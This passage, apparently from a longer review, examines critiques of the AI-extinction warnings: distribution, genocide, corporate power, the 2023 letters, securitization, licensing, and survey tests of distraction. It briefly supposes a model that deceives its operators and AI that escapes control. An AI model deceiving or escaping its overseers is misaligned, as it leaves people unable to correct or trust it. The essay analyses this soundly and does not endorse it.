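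Neither the rule nor the theory accounts for distribution. The rule depends only on whether a catastrophe happens, and the theory depends only on a total, which is the same however people divide it. The simple version of Bostrom's calculation therefore leaves out inequality, though he did not say that inequality is harmless, and he listed it among the questions on which moral philosophers disagree.

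Inequality can still matter under maxipok if it changes the chance of catastrophe. If the nine poorer people were angry enough to make the second future unstable, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe fell to 89 per cent, maxipok would favour the first plan. If a few owners could guard dangerous systems better than many competitors could, and the chance rose to 91 per cent, maxipok would favour the second. The nine people's objection to their share would not itself affect the choice in either case.

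The comparison is slightly unfair to utilitarians, because it fixes total welfare rather than total money, and money does more for poor people than for rich ones. Suppose that each doubling of income adds one unit of welfare. To get from 5 to 55 units, the lucky tenth would need fifty doublings, or about a quadrillion times their neighbours' income. With any realistic amount of wealth, utilitarians who added up welfare would want people to share it fairly widely. This doesn't defend maxipok, though, because anyone who applies only that rule doesn't add up welfare.

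### A rule for priorities

Bostrom's defence is that he offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and an aid to setting priorities, not as a theory of justice. He said that there are clearly other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. A person could use maxipok to decide which dangers to work on and another principle to choose between the two futures. John Rawls, for instance, held that society should do as well as it can by its worst-off members, and a follower of Rawls would choose the first future. Bostrom remarks in a note that his objections to a different rule with a similar name do not necessarily affect Rawls's principle.

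This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Bostrom was indifferent to injustice, but much of the critics' dispute is about priorities. Bostrom thought altruism was scarce and that people should not "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects". If the world does the most important thing first, it may never get to the second. In 2002 he wrote that everyone should ideally share the cost of reducing existential risk fairly, but that the world should still try to provide enough protection if fair sharing was impossible. Most people would agree if that were really the choice, because they would rather pay too much for protection than go without it. The argument is harder to accept if the people who say fair sharing is impossible are also those who would have to pay more under it.

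Defenders can also answer that lasting tyranny already counts as an existential catastrophe. *Existential risk*, an entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues in a glossary used by AI safety researchers, gives "permanent global totalitarianism" as an example alongside extinction. Ord includes unrecoverable dystopias. Concentrated ownership was part of the scheme from the start, since Bostrom imagined in 2002 that a small group might control the first superintelligence and that the future would then reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers".

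Bostrom added, however, that whether this would be an existential disaster depends on the owners' values. It might not be one if they ruled forever but gave everyone a long and pleasant life. To count such rule as an existential disaster, people who think it wrong to rule others without their consent would have to argue that self-government is itself part of humanity's potential. A tyranny that collapsed after a century would not be an existential disaster either. The answer works for the extreme case of permanent worldwide tyranny, but most conflicts over who profits from AI are about something milder.

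### Whose world ends

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue in *Endgame Philosophy* that genocide is an existential threat to the whole species. They write that its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the earth and install a new one. Schuster and Woods draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who called the concentration camps laboratories for testing changes in human nature. An attempt to remake humanity permanently closely resembles the second half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent curtailing of potential.

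Bostrom could agree that a genocidal regime would be an existential catastrophe if it took over the world permanently. He would deny that a genocide which stops short of this imperils everyone. He would be right about scope, and calling a genocide local does not insult its victims. The difficulty is that he ranks existential risks, at equal probability, as more serious than any others, mainly because they destroy so many future lives. By that measure, killing a whole people differs from killing everyone only in scale. But murderers who single out a people do them a wrong that a comet does not, and the survivors may lose a language and a way of life, a loss that a count of lives does not measure. Bostrom acknowledged part of this in a note to the 2013 paper, where he says that killing everybody "would at least be impartial", while genocide is often racist, but he did not go on to say how much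 that difference should matter.

Schuster and Woods also complain that Bostrom ignored what other scholars had written. He had pointed out that the database Scopus listed far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. When they repeated his search in March 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. But they also found 7,166 on genocide, a literature that researchers on existential risk had hardly used.

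Schuster and Woods are less fair about a graph of world population in the 2013 paper. Bostrom notes in the caption that the world wars and the Holocaust barely show up on it, and they think he is offering this as proof that these were not truly existential events. They see this as an example of what the philosopher Theodor Adorno meant when he wrote that "humanity" can become "the most general and empty form of privilege". But Bostrom then says that such a graph cannot show how bad extinction would be, because the main loss would be the future and not a dip in the curve. Adorno's remark makes better sense as a warning about people who pass off their own interests as everybody's. Schuster and Woods come closer to this when they observe that the field has produced no substantial critique of capitalism. For example, Bostrom lists the exhaustion of natural resources as a possible disaster but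 does not examine the economic arrangements that exhaust them.

Schuster and Woods quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured under colonialism the hardships that others dread most from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. He says many of them see themselves as living after an apocalypse. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who treats the end of a world as something new. It also helps explain why a person might not rank a danger to everyone's future above repairing damage that only some people have suffered.

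Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask of popular books on extinction and collapse, "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They answer that the writers want to secure "white futures" rather than the future in general. One of their main examples is weak evidence for this claim about motive. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that underground refuges might protect humanity from extinction if they held people who knew how to live without industry, such as hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Mitchell and Chaudhury accused him of proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate.

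In *Bizarre Accusations*, a post on his blog, Hanson replied that he had meant to hire such people with their consent, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. His argument is the stronger one. His original passage mentioned neither pay nor consent, but it did not suggest force either, and he was accused of sacrificing the people he wanted to save. Who would be admitted to a refuge, and who would choose them, are still reasonable questions. Like the dispute over climate lifeboats, they concern disasters that leave survivors, whereas extinction would end everybody's world.

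The powerful are not the only people who use apocalyptic talk. *Apocalypse from Below*, an article in political theory, places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who fear that such talk leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but it also notes that other theorists have recently tried to reclaim apocalyptic talk.

### The machine as a corporation

Critics made similar complaints about AI in particular well before the 2023 statement. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, published an opinion piece in the New York Times called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that alarm about superintelligence distracted people from discrimination that software was already causing, such as through the risk scores American courts used for defendants. She also observed that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and suggested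 that the biggest threat to them might be a machine more intelligent than they were.

Her observation may well explain why some people worry more about superintelligence than about biased software. It does not show whether superintelligence is dangerous, since people with comfortable lives can be right about a remote danger and may have more time to think about it. She had a stronger case about the software itself, because in her examples we can identify who harms whom. A defendant gets a wrong score from a program that a particular company sold to the court.

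In an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that people in Silicon Valley were afraid of a machine that would behave as their own companies already did. He began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Technology companies, Chiang wrote, also pursue their goals single-mindedly, without regard for the harm to others. He argued that a superintelligence might take almost any form, but that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine one, they picture unrestrained capitalism.

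Chiang's account of where the fear came from is incomplete. Bostrom's example in 2002 was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. The machine has no customers or competitors. Chiang could reply that it shares the corporate trait of pursuing one measure whatever the consequences. But if so, the resemblance makes the danger more believable, because companies with this trait would be building and selling the machines. The essay is most useful for explaining who creates the danger, because it puts the firm back into a story in which only the machine acts.

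*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds the same contrast in the published views of AI organisations. In material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, humans stop leading technological development and the AI becomes the main agent. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of existing systems, treats technology as political throughout. But the first group is describing what it thinks will happen after people lose control, and people still have to build the system first.

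### Who decides what humanity's potential is

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom had founded in 2005. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of global catastrophes was vital, but that existing approaches were not fit for the purpose and might even increase the harm.

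Cremer and Kemp called the dominant approach to existential risk "techno-utopian". In *Democratising Risk*, a revised version published as a book chapter, they say that it defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value (Cremer and Kemp 2024). They say this definition rests on three commitments: utilitarianism; transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to move beyond their present biology; and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They argue that most people do not share this combination of values, so scholars who rely on it while speaking for humanity as a whole are being undemocratic. They add that the approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risk.

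Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. Suppose that people everywhere voted, after long debate, to permanently ban superintelligence and the redesign of the human body, and then lived peacefully for a million years. Many people would call that a success, but under Bostrom's definition it would be a failure of the same general kind as extinction, and a follower of maxipok would have reason to oppose the result of the vote.

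A serious reply draws on Bostrom's 2013 argument that we should keep our options open because we may be confused about what is valuable. A permanent ban would close options for everyone born later. Ord similarly proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to decide what future it wants. This advice is sensible, but it also applies to building a superintelligence, which could be as irreversible as banning one. Somebody also has to decide what safety requires while the rest of humanity is still deciding.

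Cremer and Kemp also worried about securitization, which means presenting something as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures outside ordinary politics seem justified. In 2002, for example, Bostrom had imagined a country that refused controls on a technology that could destroy the biosphere. He argued that if persuasion failed, other countries would have to use or threaten force, if necessary before the country had attacked anyone. He also suggested compensating its people afterwards.

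Given the facts Bostrom stipulates, it is hard to say he was wrong, because the alternative is very probably that everyone dies. In practice, the government that wants to attack will also be the one that announces the facts. By 2013 he had recognized this problem and warned that people could exploit speculative risks to justify "self-serving aggressive action" or restrictions on civil liberties. Cremer and Kemp wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. These measures would require a government to persuade people who had nothing to gain from the attack, though they would not guarantee good judgement, since voters have supported disastrous wars.

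### Keeping the subject out of party politics

Cremer and Kemp also recommended separating the study of extinction from the ethics of what society should be like. The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020) had already done something similar in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they considered only human extinction because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They left out futures in which people survive but do not flourish, partly to avoid debating which futures those are.

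A permanent tyranny whose subjects stay alive falls outside their narrow definition. Defenders who answer the charge of ignoring distribution by saying that tyranny counts must therefore use the broad definition, which requires them to say which futures are good. If they use the narrow definition to avoid that argument, they can no longer claim that it covers tyranny.

Critch and Krueger also list politicization among the things that could impair discussion of the danger, along with false alarms, secrecy about hazardous information, and association with science fiction. They define politicization as arguments about existential safety becoming tightly linked to political ideologies. Their example is climate change, on which people's beliefs correlate strongly with their party. They also cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates for fear of seeming alarmist.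 Critics usually have to infer that those who warn about extinction would rather avoid politics, but Critch and Krueger, who give such warnings themselves, explain why they treat partisan debate as a hazard that society should try to prevent.

The reasons are good, within limits. People's ability to keep control of a machine does not depend on how they vote, and voters can reject a true warning because of the party associated with it. Critch and Krueger wanted to know whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly and whether the public and the experts agree about the risk. They hoped that society could go on making "legitimate" trade-offs, and they did not ask for experts to take over. Critics usually use "depoliticization" to mean denying that interests conflict. Critch and Krueger's position does not deny this, since two parties could accept the same estimate of the danger and still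 fight over who should pay to reduce it.

These are harder to keep apart in practice, as one of Critch and Krueger's own scenarios shows. Companies that run without human workers take over mining, manufacturing and finance, and eventually trade mostly with one another. Most people then have no economic power left to help ensure that their species survives. Critch and Krueger conclude that the world needs ways to keep humans economically relevant. But long before anyone's survival was in doubt, the owners of the first automated mine would make money from it and the miners would lose their jobs. Any tax or limit on such companies would divide those two groups, and political parties would probably take sides. The side that stood to lose from it would then have a motive to deny that the danger was real.

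Judging by the tobacco debate, people can eventually agree on the facts and still fight about the policy. Politicians still argue over how heavily to tax cigarettes, but hardly any deny that smoking causes cancer. That agreement came after cigarette companies had spent decades disputing the science.

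## The 2023 extinction statement and the case against it

Until 2023, the dispute over AI and extinction was mostly among academics and a few essayists. Two public letters that spring brought it to governments' attention, and critics responded with most of the arguments they still use.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wrote that unelected technology leaders must not make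 such decisions.

The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. They also called for new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, independent audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810.

Elon Musk signed, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But more than half of the hundred or so prominent signatories the institute listed were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

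Some critics asked who would gain from a pause. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, observed that it would mainly stop OpenAI and give other companies, including many where signatories worked, time to catch up. Musk did announce his own AI company, xAI, that July. The suspicion of self-interest doesn't extend to someone like Acemoglu, who wasn't developing a model.

The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors criticized the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation.

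Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell also published a joint reply through the DAIR Institute (2023). They wrote that the letter's imagined "digital minds" drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected that talk of such minds attributed people's decisions to machines, whereas "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI, but did not want to leave them to academics who depended on Silicon Valley money either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

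The reply's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. The signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and they wanted watermarks on synthetic media, a proposal the reply itself praised. The reply is more persuasive on who would be in charge. The signatories wanted "AI labs and independent experts" to write the safety rules together during the pause. The letter presents the rest of society mainly as needing institutions to cope with the disruption and time to adapt to it.

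The extinction statement followed on 30 May. David Krueger, who had written the 2020 paper on existential safety with Andrew Critch, had suggested a one-sentence statement that more people could agree on. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed. They included over a hundred professors of AI and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. According to the Center for AI Safety, executives from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed, but no leader from Meta did.

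The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the March letter, which asked them to stop, but all three signed the May statement, which made no specific demands. This is the best evidence in the two texts for the critics' suspicion, though the organisers had another reason to leave out demands. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an online forum, says they hoped to bring the danger into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. They also acknowledged that AI was already doing harm. The press release called it crucial to deal with that harm, and the preamble, quoted by DW, mentioned "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks".

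The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement online and then held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, 122 non-governmental organisations complained to him in an open letter that industry voices were dominating the discussion. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy.

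On the first day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London about threats "to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals, communities". Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, noted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that many people applauded Harris for mentioning current harms. But Chen thought the speech still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI".

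### Safety on whose terms?

In July 2023 the journal Science published "AI safety on whose terms?" by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Lazar describes it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as a case against a narrowly technical approach. He and Nelson wanted researchers to study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, which they called a sociotechnical approach. They argued that only this approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI, a claim still quoted in Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026). Lazar added at a workshop, reported by Stanford HAI (2024), that anyone who sets a goal like "safety" needs to understand incentives and power relations as well as the technology.

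This matters even to someone who worries only about extinction. Suppose engineers invent a reliable test of whether a model will deceive the people who run it. Under a purely technical programme, that would count as success. But a company that has spent a billion dollars on training the model may prefer not to test it, or may release it even if it fails. The test protects nobody unless someone can make the company act on the result.

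Others thought a wider meaning of "safety" would cause confusion. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quoted Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who said that risks to human civilization obviously differed from complaints about diversity in AI-generated pictures. The two do differ, and using one word for both could hide that. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports the broad meaning and says that each effort to prevent harm should be judged on its merits. Preventing extinction might still come first under that approach, but people who think it should would have to argue for it.

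Some of the people who had raised the alarm accepted much of this criticism. Krueger and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer et al., 2025), which cites Lazar and Nelson and proposes research on how people and AI systems affect one another.

The AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker founded with Kate Crawford, focused on ownership. In an April 2023 report on the power of technology companies, its researchers argued that the largest models would strengthen a few firms, because hardly anyone else had the data and computing power to build them. They wanted companies to have to prove that their products did no harm, rather than the public having to prove harm. Whittaker, by then president of the messaging service Signal, told the Observer in June that the executives giving these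 warnings could pause AI if they wanted to.

She was right that an executive who asks the world to prioritize a danger can begin at his own company. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone will lose its customers to one that does not. This may be true, but it is a reason to ask for a law that stops every company, and the executives did not ask for one in the statement. Her objection does not apply to most of the professors who signed, since they had no data centres to shut down. Critics can reply, as the DAIR authors did, that many academics depend on the industry's money. That might explain why a professor would praise AI, but it less obviously explains why he would say that AI could kill everyone.

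Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," and the philosopher Émile Torres criticized the ideas behind the warnings. They named these ideas TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are beliefs that technology should take people beyond their present bodies, lifespans or planet. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Gebru and Torres argued in the journal First Monday in 2024 that this bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics and inspires both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it.

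Their most relevant argument here concerns who belongs to "humanity". A transhumanist may include digital minds that replace everybody now alive, and so might not consider the replacement extinction, though most people would. Two people could therefore sign the same sentence but fear different things, as Torres suggested in a June 2023 essay for Salon.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report two replies, that TESCREAL conflates distinct ideas and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The list of signatories supports both. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who had written a book against technological human enhancement twenty years earlier, signed the extinction statement. TESCREAL may explain why some founders and donors took up the subject, but it cannot show that their warning is false or that everyone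 who repeats it shares their hopes.

### The argument, premise by premise

These critics differ in emphasis, but we can assemble a common argument from their writing. We can assess its conceptual premises by thinking about what the words imply, but its premises about how people behave need evidence.

1. People who warn of extinction present AI as the actor, humanity as the victim, and experts or companies as the rescuers. (Needs evidence from the texts.)
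2. People build, own and run AI systems, so a story in which only the machine acts leaves out those responsible for it. (Conceptual.)
3. Listeners who accept this story blame the machine more and its owners less. (Needs evidence.)
4. Every way of reducing the danger costs some people more than others, so their interests conflict even if they all want to survive. (Mostly conceptual.)
5. A story in which humanity is the victim treats these opposed interests as one. (Apparently conceptual.)
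6. Governments that accept the story choose remedies that leave the ownership of AI alone. (Needs evidence.)
7. So the warnings protect the owners and keep the conflict over AI out of politics.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. The May statement leaves out the companies, but it also leaves out any rescuers. The March letter describes the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", which makes them villains alongside the machines, and then casts them as rescuers who help to write the rules. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He thus presented the companies as a possible source of harm, even if he went on to offer their help.

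The word "race" may hide more than the word "AI" does. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps disagree about how much control developers have. Researchers who worry about extinction tend to see the future as partly fixed by competition between firms and countries, while the DAIR authors answered that the race was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Both can be right. Harman, for example, describes factory owners who cannot afford to stop while their rivals carry on. A government could remove that pressure by making them all stop, so belief in the race can support strict rules as easily as resignation.

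The second premise is true, but it matters only if listeners don't work out for themselves who is responsible. Doctors who say that asbestos causes cancer also describe a danger without mentioning any company, and victims used the doctors' findings to sue the manufacturers. AI may differ from asbestos because listeners can imagine that it has intentions of its own. The critics of 2023 offered no test of the third premise, that people then excuse the manufacturer. Researchers have since run experiments on a related question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from other harms.

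The fourth premise is hard to deny, since a halt, a licence and public ownership would each have different losers.

The fifth premise does not follow from the meaning of "humanity", though it appears to. A writer can say that everyone is in danger and also that some people are causing the danger. The essay in The Nation, one of the harshest replies to the extinction statement, does both when it concludes that Silicon Valley, rather than AI, is "the existential risk to humanity". Critics need the weaker claim that listeners who hear that everyone is in danger infer that everyone shares a common interest, and that claim needs evidence too.

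The sixth premise is the most important for policy, and people who warned of extinction soon provided counterexamples. A week after the March pause letter, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that it did not go far enough. He wanted to shut down all large computing clusters, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The owners would keep their clusters, but the clusters would be nearly worthless to them. The pause letter was milder but still called for binding rules, including a moratorium and liability for harm. Bristow and colleagues note that the two camps support many of the same policies and that both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

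A shared danger can be a strong reason to restrain an owner. Most legal systems let people largely do as they like with their own property until they put others at risk. If an AI system could kill everyone, everyone has an interest in what its owner does with it, and the owner can hardly call the matter private. Some socialists have since defended the extinction warning on similar grounds. The seventh line of the critics' argument therefore follows only when the speaker or the government stops short of concluding that the owner should be restrained, and the critics have to show this for particular proposals.

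### Securitization and the licensing proposals

Cremer and Kemp had worried about securitization two years before these letters. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. They were less interested in whether a threat is real than in what people achieve by declaring it. A speaker announces that something valuable, usually a state or a nation, will not survive without urgent action. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the authorities can then take exceptional measures, such as imprisoning suspects without trial.

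In 1998 the three scholars thought humanity was a weak candidate for the thing under threat. People are loyal to a nation partly because it has rivals, and humanity has none. Buzan and Wæver gave the larger scale more attention in a 2009 article, where they used the term "macrosecuritization" for threats to something bigger than a state. Their examples included nuclear weapons and global warming, which people had presented as physical dangers to all humankind. If such a claim succeeds, it can reorganise many smaller conflicts. During the Cold War, for instance, governments treated local strikes and civil wars as parts of one worldwide struggle.

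The theory fits the extinction statement only in part. The speakers were scientists and executives, whose authority came from knowing the technology. The threatened object was the human species, and the audience was governments and the public, who the organisers thought were not yet ready to listen. But the signatories proposed no exceptional measures, even though they compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which have led governments to close schools and keep large secrets. Yudkowsky's article fits much better, because he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by airstrike, a measure far outside ordinary politics.

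The licensing proposals of 2023 are a harder case. On 16 May Altman asked the senators for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, senators from opposite parties, released a legislative plan that included licensing and a right for individuals to sue. In October the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published "AI Licensing for a Better Future", an open letter on three policies meant to address both current and future harms.

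To critics, this looked like an industry choosing its own regulators. The Nation's writer pointed out that Altman's plan would protect companies with enough money to spend on safety. Altman had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI law, then withdrew the threat within days. In a more damaging example from the essay, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said on television that existing companies should set the limits because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible". Wood and Flinders would recognize this as depoliticization, because Schmidt was claiming that only one of the interested parties was competent to decide.

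A fixed licensing cost would burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and auditors. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. A few days after the hearing, OpenAI responded in a post on superintelligence that smaller models should need no licence. Only a firm that wanted to compete with OpenAI's most advanced models would then pay. But by Altman's account, training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A firm that can raise that much can probably afford the licence too, so the fee might do little more to keep competitors out. The greater danger is that the established companies help write the standards and choose ones they already meet.

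Even so, licensing is not an exceptional measure. Governments license doctors, airlines and nuclear power stations under ordinary law, and courts can review the decisions. Licensing can depoliticize a choice by moving it from elected politicians to an agency, as happens with a central bank, but securitization theory adds little to the explanation. The American government came closer to an exceptional measure on 30 October, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on their most powerful models without a vote in Congress. As O'Sullivan points out, Biden's order also mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, but its firmest duties fell on the makers of large models. That supports his view that policy followed the fear of future systems. It also counts against the theory that such fear serves the companies, since they had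 to hand over information. The order did not affect their ownership of the models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Later versions of the argument

O'Sullivan mainly contributes to the analysis of the rescuer role. He argues that executives have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians", who need huge amounts of capital and little regulation to protect everyone from what they are building. Each can also justify going faster by pointing to a competitor who might be less careful. Public debate seems dispensable in such an emergency. This argument is close to securitization theory, but here the exceptional powers go to private companies, and the public is asked to trust them.

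O'Sullivan's best evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board said Altman had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him had resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's purpose had always been profit, not saving humanity.

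On another reading, the language of humanity gave OpenAI's directors a formal right to overrule the owners for a few days. The company's charter states that its primary duty is to humanity, and the non-profit board had the legal power to enforce that duty against investors. The directors failed because they had almost no support among the people whose work or money the company needed. This suggests that a promise to humanity has little effect unless people outside the company can enforce it, which O'Sullivan would accept.

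His remedies are also closer to his opponents' than his tone suggests. He wants workers to share in decisions about the software used to manage them, and he wants important computing resources to be publicly or cooperatively owned. The March 2023 letter includes neither proposal. But he also suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they release a system, and that treaties might limit the most dangerous research. The letter's signatories had similarly asked for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" and for a halt until experts could agree on the rules.

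In addition to their complaint of false neutrality, Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch argue that worrying about extinction costs a company no money in the near term, whereas taking its current harms seriously might cost it some. They reason that AI's makers keep their profits if it stays under control, and that the profits no longer matter if it escapes control and kills everyone.

This argument holds for the catastrophe itself but overlooks the cost of preventing it. A company that stopped training, whether because it believed the warning or because governments forced it to, would lose money immediately. Companies can therefore discuss extinction comfortably only while nobody takes expensive action to prevent it. Loi and colleagues can fairly say that this was often the case, and that executives preferred to fund safety research, which costs much less than stopping training.

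AlgorithmWatch also describes a route to disaster that it thinks longtermists neglect, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and countries therefore cannot deal with an existential threat. It admits that demonstrating this bias among longtermists would take empirical research. If the argument is right, though, people who care most about extinction also have a reason to care about present injustice. The two concerns would then compete for money but not conflict in principle, and AlgorithmWatch mainly objects to those who use very large numbers of future people to outweigh everything else.

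Technical work on "alignment" attempts to make AI systems pursue human goals. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) objects that researchers in this field who talk of human interests assume that those interests are universal and free of conflict. His example is *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both 2023 letters. A machine that does what "humans" want would have to choose whenever an employer and an employee want different things, and somebody would have to tell it how to choose.

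The objection is a good one, but Russell is a poor target, because part of his book discusses how a machine should weigh the preferences of many people who disagree. However, he treats this largely as a problem of finding the right rule for adding preferences together, and people who lose under a rule may care more about whether they had any say in choosing it than about how well it adds preferences. Grba's criticism of another signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, is more careful. Grba grants that Tegmark admits in *Life 3.0* that human goals conflict, but criticizes him for not going on to discuss present inequalities of power.

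Grba also thinks that engineers who say they are building something dangerous without knowing how to make it safe should lose some of their professional standing, and that their employers' motives deserve suspicion. We would think the same of a civil engineer who said his bridge might well collapse and kept building it. Even if he answered that a worse engineer would otherwise build it, we would still want an inspector with the power to close the site. Wanting an inspector doesn't depend on doubting the engineer's warning, and the need is more urgent if he is right.

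## Does talk of extinction push other concerns aside? Tests from 2024 to 2026

Critics of the 2023 warnings said that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. That June, the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). A few weeks later, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues explained in Noema how the distraction might work. People and institutions have limited attention, they wrote, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

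Talk of extinction might push other concerns aside by changing what individuals worry about, what the press and the public treat as pressing, or what governments and donors do. These are three separate questions of fact, and the answers could differ, since a minister may act on a warning that most voters have ignored.

### What individuals worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested the first possibility directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

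One group saw five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the opening lines of the story. A second group saw five about immediate dangers, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

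The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for multiple tests, and a dash marks a result that Hoes and Gilardi did not report.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
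| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If worry about extinction displaced worry about immediate harm, most of the values in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The third study was a better test because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. It found a small rise. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points either way, so this result makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely but does not rule out one of up to about 0.18.

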